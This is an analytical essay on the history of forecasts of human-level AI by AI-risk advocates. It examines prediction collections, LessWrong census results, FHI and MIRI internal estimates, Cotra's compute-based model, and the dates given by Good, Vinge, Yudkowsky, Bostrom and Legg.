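AI Impacts grouped people by their work, not by whether they worried about AI risk. The "AGI researcher" group only partly matches early AI-risk advocates. It includes people who wanted to build AGI and saw little danger in it, and it leaves out philosophers such as Bostrom, who is elsewhere in the collection. The "futurist" group is no better a match, because it includes enthusiasts such as Kurzweil. The medians in the table therefore cannot settle whether advocates expected human-level AI sooner than other researchers.

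There is a further problem with using the collection as a baseline for the advocates. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by where they came from:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the mailing lists Extropy Chat and SL4.
- 23 came from Kruel's interviews.
- The rest, about 19, came from elsewhere.

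Yudkowsky was very active on Extropy Chat, and Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, which MIRI had created. More than half of the predictions therefore came from the advocates' own social circle or from interviews published on their website, although the interviewees were varied and included a Fields medallist and a historian. The searchers were working for MIRI, and Muehlhauser thought searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

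Comparing an advocate with this collection largely means comparing them with their acquaintances, so an advocate who matched its median of 2042 could still have expected human-level AI much sooner than the wider profession did. The collection also overlaps with Kruel's interviews, so it is not independent of the surveys, and their rough agreement on the 2040s is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The optimism of the pioneers

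Only six of the predictions date from before 1980, but all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the collection. If the pioneers had been no more optimistic than later predictors, each of their predictions would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

The mathematician I. J. Good is the most relevant of them because the later advocates took up his idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

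Some of the other famous quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Muehlhauser traced Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, though, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. The shortest timeline, three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Darrach, who attributed it to Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

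The pioneers' public statements were also a poor guide to their colleagues' opinions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats the later dates in Michie's 1972 poll as substantial evidence that the field was less optimistic than the six statements suggest, since ten times as many people answered the poll as made those statements. Muehlhauser observed that the great majority of early AI publications gave no timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

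After about 1973, even the optimists mostly stopped publishing predictions. The searchers found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Muehlhauser's impression was that researchers still remembered the failure of the early hype. On a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". When the first advocates began writing around 2000, AI researchers had a professional reason to keep quiet if they expected human-level AI soon. Advocates didn't have that reason, which may explain some of the apparent gap between the two groups.

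Armstrong and Sotala argued that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the fifteen that had already failed, because the failed predictions were spread over roughly the same number of years ahead as the rest. AI Impacts rejected this inference. If three people in 1990 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012, but the third could not have failed yet. Any list of failures therefore contains too many short predictions. It is better to compare predictions from before and after 2000 directly, and these do look similar in how many years ahead they place AI. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it left until AI is only 0.13.

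### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later coined the term "Maes-Garreau law" for people's supposed tendency to predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. One might naturally suspect this of early advocates who came from transhumanist mailing lists, where people hoped technology would extend their lives.

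If the law held, older people would give much shorter timelines. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in a little under 50 years, and a 70-year-old would predict it in a little under 10. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation.

A few extreme answers can hide a modest pattern in a correlation, and one prediction made in 2012 put AI in 3012. But Armstrong and Sotala also tested the law another way and again found little support. They estimated when the people behind 55 predictions would die, and only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

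Both results are evidence against the idea that people choose a date to fit their own lifespan. The dates may still have fallen within people's lifetimes, since most people under 50 can expect to live to see a date 30 years ahead. The results also don't rule out wishful thinking that affects the young and the old equally.

### Who speaks up, and who joins

People who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons:

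- People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold.
- Someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause for concern than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so talks about it more.
- A person writing a book about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, and probably won't if they expect it in 2080.

The second reason applies directly to the advocates, because it implies that people who expected human-level AI soon would be over-represented among those who warned about its risks.

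AI Impacts estimated the total effect by comparing surveys with public statements from similar people, and found that the statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier. The evidence for that figure is thin. The AGI-09 attendees gave a date 7 years later than AGI researchers did in public statements. The AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a date 11 years later than AI researchers did in public statements, but the AGI researchers he interviewed gave one 2 years earlier than their counterparts. Three other surveys fell within the range of the comparable statements. The largest gap, 23 years, uses 2062 as the median for public statements by "others". With AI Impacts' other figure for that median, 2101, the survey date is 16 years earlier than the statements. However, the minimum probable year can be later than the date a person really believes, so the true gap may be larger than the measured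 one.

People who expect AGI soon tend to work on it, which adds a second bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this bias is unlikely to exceed the whole gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, which is about two decades.

That gap could also have other explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people often do, or they may know something that others don't. Grace considered whether the shape of the two groups' predictions favored one explanation, and judged that all of them fit roughly equally well. A group can also be both selected and well informed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that today's AI company leaders are obviously selected to be bullish, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

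### An invented example

A hypothetical example can show how large a gap selection produces by itself. Suppose that in 2010, 90 people each give a median date for the arrival of human-level AI. They have the same evidence and equally good judgement, but the evidence is weak, so their dates vary by chance. Ten people say 2020, ten say 2030, and so on for each decade up to 2100. The median of the 90 dates is 2060.

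Now suppose that everyone who expects AI within 30 years becomes an advocate and nobody else does. The advocates are then the 30 people who said 2020, 2030 or 2040. Their median is 2030, and the median of the other 60 is 2075. The advocates expect AI 45 years sooner than the others, although nobody in the example is a worse forecaster than anyone else.

Other rules for who becomes an advocate give very different results with the same 90 people:

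| Who becomes an advocate | Advocates | Their median | Compared with all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who expects AI by 2040, and nobody else | 30 | 2030 | 30 years earlier |
| Everyone who expects AI by 2040, and half of the rest | 60 | 2045 | 15 years earlier |
| Half of the people at each date | 45 | 2060 | The same |
| A fifth of those who expect AI by 2040, and half of the rest | 36 | 2070 | 10 years later |

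In the second row, some people join because they fear the outcome, even though they expect slow progress. In the third, timelines don't affect who joins. The last row could plausibly happen because people who expect AI soon and like the prospect may go off to build it, which would fit the early dates AGI researchers gave. Those left to worry about AI would then include more people who think on the scale of centuries, the kind of person FHI was set up to employ.

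The true rule probably lay somewhere between the first row and the third, since people with short timelines have strong reasons to speak up. But it was not the rule in the first row, because MIRI's collection includes a forecast by Armstrong himself, filed under the non-experts, that put human-level AI in 2207. He made it in "Chaining God", a 2007 manuscript on AI and trust. Armstrong no longer stood by that date by the time he released the data, but he had been working on how to control such a machine while expecting it to be two centuries away.

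## Polls and internal estimates inside the AI-risk community

Polls of the advocates' own community avoid some of the bias in published predictions, which come only from people who chose to announce a date. The largest polls are the LessWrong censuses, which drew over a thousand replies a year from 2011. The most revealing is a private exercise at FHI with only eight participants. LessWrong readers gave later dates for human-level AI than surveyed researchers did, while FHI's staff gave much earlier ones.

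### The LessWrong censuses

Scott Alexander ran a census of the site's readers in 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. He asked what year they expected the Singularity and which disaster they thought most likely to wipe out most of humanity. The last column shows how many chose unfriendly AI.

| Census | Respondents | Median date | Middle half of dates | Chose unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
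| 2009 | Fewer than 200 | 2067 | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050–2150 | 16.5% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – | – | 13.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 | 2060–2150 | 14.2% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 16.2% |

Alexander included the question in 2012 but left the answers out of his summary. Nearly 1,200 people answered it in each of the next two years. The 2013 median excludes answers that were dates in the past or strings of nines.

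The readers' estimate of the time left until the Singularity rose from 58 years in 2009 to 69 in 2011 and 76 in 2013, then stayed at 76 in 2014. Only about 40% of the 2013 respondents said they had taken an earlier census, so the increase may come from new readers rather than from people changing their minds.

The 2009 figure is the weakest. The mean answer that year was 9899 AD, which Alexander blamed on one person who had answered 100,000 AD. If everyone else gave a date in the next century or so, a mean that high implies that only about a dozen people answered the question. If many more answered, several of them must have given remote dates.

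The 2011 questionnaire might have made the dates too late, because the question followed one that mentioned 2100, which readers could have taken as a starting point. Alexander changed the order after 104 replies and found no significant difference. If anything, the dates shifted in the opposite direction to the one he was worried about.

The early censuses also didn't say whether to assume that a singularity would ever happen. One reader didn't assume it and kept adding years until the total probability reached 50%, which gave a much later date than the assumption would have. In 2012 Alexander explicitly asked for the median date assuming that a singularity would happen. If he kept the new wording, the median became nine or ten years later, whereas it should have become earlier if confusion had caused the late dates. Without the assumption, the readers' dates would have been later still.

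These dates were late for the time. Attendees of FHI's 2011 Winter Intelligence conference gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI, and only about a quarter gave a date after 2080, the readers' median. The readers' 2013 median was 39 years later than the median for the most-cited AI authors in the 2012–13 survey and 49 years later than the median for that survey's full sample. About three quarters of the readers gave 2060 or later, so a few extreme answers can't explain the gap.

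People interested in future technology gave very different dates. AI Impacts lists a 2007 poll of 888 people, apparently futurists, with a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050, and a 2005 poll of 26 people in technology with a median of 2085. LessWrong readers generally did not predict a singularity early enough to save their own lives. In 2011 their median date was 2080, but the median respondent was 25 and, by standard life tables, could expect to live to about 2063.

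### A later event, or the wrong people?

Two arguments might reconcile these results with the view that advocates expected human-level AI early. The first is that a singularity comes after human-level AI, perhaps long after, so the readers may have expected human-level AI quite soon.

The 2012–13 survey gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI. Adding 30 years to their date of 2050 for HLMI gives about 2080 for superintelligence, the same as the readers' date for the Singularity in 2011 and about ten years earlier than the readers' later dates. (Medians don't add up exactly, but the error shouldn't matter here.)

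On that interpretation, the readers agreed with the most-cited authors in 2011. They could have expected human-level AI sooner than those authors only if they allowed more than 30 years between it and the Singularity. That is hard to believe, because the site's founder argued that a machine able to improve itself might leave humans behind very quickly. If readers typically allowed five years, then in 2011 they expected human-level AI in about 2075. One LessWrong commenter, answering someone who had cited Kurzweil's date of 2045, gave a median for human-level AI itself near the end of the century, even assuming that no catastrophe intervened.

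The other explanation, that the readers weren't advocates, is stronger. In 2011 only 3.9% of respondents worked in AI, and more respondents feared an engineered pandemic than feared AI. At least three quarters of those who reported their donations in 2013 had given nothing to MIRI or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

But the readers closest to the advocates don't seem to have expected a singularity sooner than other readers did. In *2014 Survey Results*, respondents' average agreement with MIRI's mission was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Alexander printed a long list of correlations between answers, going down to about 0.1. Agreement with MIRI's mission and donations to MIRI both appear in it many times, but never paired with the date of the Singularity. If the list is complete down to that size, agreement with MIRI explained no more than about 1% of the variation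 in dates.

Readers who agreed with MIRI's mission were probably slightly more worried about a global catastrophe than other readers. Agreement had a correlation of −0.17 with answers to the catastrophe question. Alexander took this to mean that MIRI's supporters were less worried, and called it weird. But the average answer was 72%, close to what readers gave in earlier years for the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe by 2100, which suggests that they were giving that chance again.

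A few extreme dates can distort this kind of correlation, and the 2014 answers had a standard deviation of 357 years, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. MIRI's staff would also have been a tiny part of the sample, so the censuses are weak evidence about the advocates, though they are good evidence about the advocates' audience.

### FHI's staff in 2017

In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at FHI to draw curves showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year. Nobody saw anyone else's curve. Ord described the results in December 2025 on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

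The eight people gave medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, which was 17 years away at the time. Ord himself had given that date.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 had a combined forecast of about 2061 for HLMI, 27 years later than FHI's date. When they named a year directly, their median was 2056, 22 years later than FHI's. Seven of the eight FHI dates fell before both figures. If FHI's staff had been no different from the researchers, the chance of at least seven of the eight dates falling before the researchers' median would have been 9/256, or about 3.5%. That calculation treats the eight dates as independent, but people who work together and discuss the subject probably influence one another.

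Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. AGI need not be cheaper than human labour, as the 2016 survey required of HLMI, so people should expect AGI somewhat earlier. It would be surprising if this difference accounted for more than 20 years, but a change of wording in the 2016 survey shifted forecasts by more than that.

Ord described the participants as many of FHI's well-known staff, so some were missing, including Bostrom. The median would have stayed at 2034 whatever date he gave. To move it to 2061, Ord would have had to add at least six more people who all gave dates in the late 2060s or later. FHI may have had six such people, but nothing suggests that Ord left them out on purpose.

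The timing of the disclosure is a better reason for caution. Ord published the figures eight years later, when early dates looked more reasonable than they had in 2017, and he used them to answer a criticism of his own circle. If the median had been 2070, he might never have mentioned the exercise. But he was relying on saved curves, not memory, and he included the date of 2024, which had already proved too early. In a separate reply, the philosopher William MacAskill remembered Ord's median at the time as 15 years, close to the recorded 17.

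MacAskill also recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. As he remembered it, a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on safety had begun to argue that AGI was five years away, and DeepMind's game-playing programs had unsettled people. FHI may therefore have been unusually anxious when the exercise took place. Attendees at FHI's 2011 conference had put human-level AI 39 years away. The two groups were mostly different people, but opinion around FHI seems to have moved a long way in six years.

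Ord expected AGI early but was not a pessimist. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which Yudkowsky considers far too low.

### MIRI's statement

MIRI reported a similar shift in April 2017 but gave much less detail. Its senior staff had reconsidered their timelines since the previous August and now thought short ones more likely. On average, research staff gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher probability" than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI added that its researchers had no consensus and that, in aggregate, they saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

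This is too vague to show whether MIRI's staff disagreed with other researchers. If "medium-to-high" meant 50%, their median was 2035, almost the same as at FHI. If it meant 80%, they could have been close to the surveyed researchers, whose combined forecast also gave HLMI a better than even chance of arriving after 2035. MIRI seems never to have published the individual estimates. In 2018 it said that many of its staff thought short timelines were at least plausible, that staff disagreed considerably, and that it did not want a strategy that would be safe only if timelines were short.

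### Open Philanthropy, from Karnofsky to Cotra

Open Philanthropy published more of its reasoning than FHI or MIRI did. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The technical advisers he had talked to most on the subject were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three fairly junior researchers he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He warned that they weren't a representative sample of the field and that relying on them was risky.

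In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra produced a much longer analysis, with a median of about 2050. She asked when somebody would first be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative system. She estimated the amount needed using several comparisons, or anchors, many of them biological. The lowest started from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and came to about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations with the methods of 2020. The highest started from all the animal brains in evolutionary history and came to about 10⁴¹. She assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, and that developers could afford more computation as chips improved and budgets rose. Each anchor thus gave a year when a developer could first afford the required computation, and she combined the anchors according to how plausible she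 found them.

One of the middle anchors, for example, requires about 3 × 10³⁴ operations in 2020. The requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, to about 3 × 10³¹ operations in 2040. If a developer can afford that many operations in 2040, this anchor puts transformative AI in that year.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the final date depends heavily on how much weight each gets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled getting a median of around 2030 after changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate. He still considered her report the best thing written on timelines. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050, people are probably starting from an intuition and looking for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had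 changed his intuitions, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection that the model hardly narrows the range.

Cotra's forecast was also for an unusually demanding event. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum, pointed out that she defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year, which would double it in under four years. In late 2025, Barnett still thought a median of around 2050 for this was reasonable, and his own was around 2045. Someone could agree with him and still expect AGI much sooner.

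Even so, Cotra's date was about 11 years earlier than the researchers' combined forecast from 2016. Some of her assumptions were also bold for the time. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

### The dispute over what the funders believed

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that Cotra's timeline was much too long and had done harm. In a December 2025 post, he argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists in Oxford had held bad timelines and put the chance of ruin too low, and that people with these beliefs had controlled the funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with a median under 30 years, or a chance of ruin above 10%, had exercised real power over grants before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He did not count conceding a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a man in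 an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it had a 10% chance of going down within a week.

Ord's eight medians were a good answer to the part about Oxford, at least for FHI. MacAskill said his own views on timelines had been wrong, but that nobody should treat him as representative of everyone in Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another of the Oxford group, thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating but was right about the direction in which the group's beliefs differed from his own.

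Open Philanthropy's position is harder to establish. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre it funded agreed that, around 2020, the organisation's view was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra estimated in her report. These accounts are compatible, since an organisation can publish one estimate while many of its staff and advisers privately hold another.

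The former grantee denied that the 30-year median had much effect on technical grants. Funders of safety research usually focus on the possibility that AI comes early, because they have more influence over what happens in that case. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had targeted scenarios with timelines under 30 years and a risk above 10%. This commenter cited Karnofsky's statement that he would have ranked the cause lower without the chance of AI within 20 years.

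Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He argued that a funder who thinks AI is probably distant and survivable attracts researchers who agree, or who learn to write as if they did. The former grantee remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to state an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it. This shows that the organisation knew about the problem, but it doesn't show that the precaution worked.

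The replies are more convincing about what the money was for, and Yudkowsky is right about the published median, though that doesn't settle whether the median was a mistake. One commenter, titotal, objected that nobody could call the timelines bad before AGI had arrived. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had attacked Cotra's date without publishing a median of his own.

The quarrel also shows how little the label "AI-risk community" says about a person's timeline:

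| Who | Year | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | 2014 | Singularity | 2090 |
| FHI staff, earliest of eight | 2017 | AGI | 2024 |
| FHI staff, middle of eight | 2017 | AGI | 2034 |
| FHI staff, latest of eight | 2017 | AGI | 2079 |
| Cotra at Open Philanthropy | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |

Eight colleagues at one institute gave forecasts for the same event that differed by up to 55 years, twice the gap between their median and the surveyed researchers' combined forecast.

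### Timelines kept private

Several people in this community had short timelines that they didn't publish. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, but it fits MacAskill's recollection that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017.

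FHI's public writing from that period doesn't reveal its staff's forecasts either. A 2017 report that it helped write for Finland's foreign ministry cited the 2012–13 survey's median of 2040 for human-level AI and said that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence within a century. It didn't mention that half a dozen of FHI's own staff expected AGI by 2035.

Outsiders heard rumours that MIRI's staff privately expected AGI much sooner than they said in public, and around 2019 somebody asked on LessWrong whether this was true. People replied with several statements in which MIRI had called short timelines plausible. The questioner had already seen them, and said they didn't sound like what he had heard in private.

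This secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction to the publication bias in the older collections of predictions. By 2017 some advocates who expected AI soon worried that saying so could start a race, so their public statements from those years may make the community's timelines look longer than they were. People who expected AI later could also have stayed silent. The former grantee avoided the subject because he thought nobody knew the answer and that arguing about it polarised people and wasted time.

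## What named advocates said, and when

Several of the best-known advocates published dates, which later writers tend to reduce to a single year. Kevin Kelly's examples for his Maes-Garreau law list Bostrom as predicting the Singularity for 2004 and Yudkowsky for 2005. Yudkowsky had given a range of 2005 to 2020. Bostrom's 2004 seems to come from a paper in which he gave it as the earliest year when a supercomputer might match the raw processing power of a brain. He hadn't predicted a singularity for that year.

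### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good made his most quoted forecast in 1965. He had earlier guessed an arrival date of 1978, and he later guessed 1994. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. His median was therefore 2000 or earlier, at most 35 years away.

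Good fits awkwardly among the advocates because he wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. He mentioned control only briefly, as the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Minsky made a similar forecast in 1967, claiming that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was more careful. In 1960 he supposed that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Good's last estimate for the machine's arrival was 1994, 22 years after Michie's 1972 poll. Most respondents to that poll expected a longer wait, though about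 three in ten expected a shorter one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named actual years because a friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years.

The event Vinge predicted was broader than human-level AI. It could also come about through computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He thought enhancing people was probably a much easier route than AI alone, so his date for AI alone may have been later.

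A workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 offers a rough comparison. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as a brain was 10 to 40 years away (2002 to 2032). Vinge expected superhuman intelligence in almost exactly the same period. He thought the software would probably come after the hardware, so his forecast required the hardware to arrive fairly early in that period. The participants were hardly sceptics, since the workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge accepted that, if they were right, the Singularity might never happen.

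In notes from 2003, ten years after his forecast, Vinge still found the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable (reprinted in Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*). But he had come to think that his original essay left out the strongest objection, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise the software.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky (1996) was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on a mailing list. In the message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, he told readers to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible" but gave no date. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could not find a version of the essay older than one updated in 2000, so any date in the surviving text may have been added several years after the announcement.

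Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of "no later than 2010" was about nanotechnology, not AI. He said it was close to other enthusiasts' views, and believed that Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines, was then estimating roughly 2013. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive first because he was nearly certain that people would misuse nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be preferable. He explained that he was describing how to change the future rather than projecting its course, and he didn't claim that the target was the most likely date.

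Yudkowsky made real forecasts over the next two years. In 2001 he expected his own team's AI around 2008 or 2010. In January 2002 a correspondent on a mailing list recalled him saying, a year earlier, that the Singularity would come between 2008 and 2025. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: When Singularity?* that he didn't remember that prediction, and gave his current one as 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

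He later explained that he had produced the wider range by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The width therefore depended on his own judgment, without any outside check such as the accuracy of earlier forecasts.

Muehlhauser knew of no surveys between 1972 and 2005 that would show what AI researchers thought at the time. But Yudkowsky's forecast was early even compared with others that put AI soon. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human around 2029, and the AGI researchers in AI Impacts' collection, who made their predictions from 2000 onwards, had a median of 2033. Yudkowsky's likely range ended in 2015, 14 years before Kurzweil's date and 18 years before the AGI researchers' median.

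### Bostrom's case for 2033

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033.

1. **How much computation a brain does.** Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had scaled up from the retina, whose work engineers know how to imitate, and got only 10¹⁴.
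2. **When computers will match it.** The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings. With one doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines of that size.
3. **When people will know how to program it.** His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough in about 15 years, or by 2012.
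4. **How soon superintelligence follows.** He expected it shortly after human-level AI, since faster chips alone would make the AI think faster, and AIs would help to design their successors.

Adding the decade of waiting to the latest hardware date gives 2034, close to the end of his period. But the later hardware dates relied on Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, continuing for more than 15 years, and he wrote that it probably had little predictive value beyond that.

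In an early version of his paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that he was attempting "to outline the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive by 2033. In a postscript added in March 2008, he wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because somebody could also outline a case against, and that all things considered he gave less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by that date. The word was already in the early version, so he hadn't added the hedge afterwards, but it doesn't show what probability he had in mind in 1997.

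Bostrom (2000) was just as careful in his other early statement, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, where he argued only that machines as intelligent as people "might well appear" by about 2050. That claim is consistent with a median estimate of either 2040 or 2080.

Bostrom's 2008 postscript is more useful for comparing him with others. In it, he put his median for superintelligence after 2033 and gave no upper limit. AGI-09 attendees, asked a year later, gave 2040 for AI passing the Turing test. Bostrom may have agreed with them or expected AI decades later, but the postscript doesn't show that he had short timelines.

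### Legg and the Singularity Institute, 2009 to 2013

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, counts as both an AGI researcher and an early advocate, because he worked on building AGI and told Kruel in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In December 2009, he wrote on his blog that he had predicted for about ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He also gave a new, more precise estimate, a probability curve that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028.

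At the end of 2011 Legg left his estimate unchanged and described it as a log-normal curve, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. If the peak of such a curve is m years away and the mean is M years away, the median is the cube root of m × M². Legg's peak was 14 years away and his mean was 17, which puts his median about 16 years away, in 2027. That was early even for an AGI researcher, 13 years before the AGI-09 attendees' date for the Turing test and 23 years before the median at FHI's 2011 conference.

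The Singularity Institute had by then stopped giving dates. Muehlhauser, who ran it, and his colleague Anna Salamon argued in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They listed developments that might speed progress, such as better algorithms and larger datasets, and others that might slow it, such as an end to Moore's law.

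In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Muehlhauser committed himself even less. He thought that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years (by 2043), or that it would take more than 100 (past 2113). The most-cited researchers' median of 2050, from the survey that was just finishing, is consistent with that view, so readers couldn't tell from either text whether he expected AI sooner or later than they did. By contrast, the institute's founder had given a likely range of eight years a decade earlier.

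### The late dates in *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book, after reporting the survey he ran with Müller, Bostrom wrote that the expert medians lacked "enough probability mass on later arrival dates". People quote this sentence more often than any other to show that an advocate expected AI late.

Bostrom objected to the 90% date, which was 2075 in the full sample. He thought more than 10% of the probability should fall after 2075, but he didn't say which earlier years should get less, and the median depends on that. The three forecasters in this table are invented, and all of them could agree with his statement.

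| | 10% date | 50% date | Chance of no HLMI by 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, full sample | 2022 | 2040 | 10% |
| First forecaster | 2020 | 2035 | 20% |
| Second forecaster | 2022 | 2040 | 20% |
| Third forecaster | 2030 | 2055 | 20% |

The second forecaster takes the extra ten points entirely from the years between 2040 and 2075, so the median doesn't change. If Bostrom would instead have taken them proportionally from every year before 2075, each earlier probability would shrink to eight ninths of its value, the 50% chance by 2040 would become 44%, and the median would move to about 2045. That's a natural way to make the correction, so the remark is slight evidence that his median was later than the experts'. But the difference is only about five years, and it depends on an assumption about his reasoning that he never confirmed.

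Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom thought it reasonable to give human-level AI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and a smaller but real chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. This suggests that his median was somewhere near the experts' and that he was less sure of it than they were. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for the book's publication, Bostrom (2014) called the timing difficult to predict and tried to correct reviewers who had misunderstood his position.

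He also said there that some other dangerous technology might destroy humanity first. His remark about late dates assumed no such disaster, as did the survey. Without that assumption his date would have been even later, but so would everyone else's.

### Yudkowsky after 2002: bets, remarks and inferences

After the early forecasts, Yudkowsky published very little about dates. His long debate with Robin Hanson in 2008 was about how fast an AI would improve once it was built, which readers often confuse with how soon one will be built. A commenter on Caplan's blog says he made a bet with Yudkowsky that same year. He paid Yudkowsky $10 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence with no concern for human values and the world survives it. Yudkowsky could have accepted those terms whether he expected superintelligence in 2020 or in 2120, so the bet doesn't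 show when he expected it.

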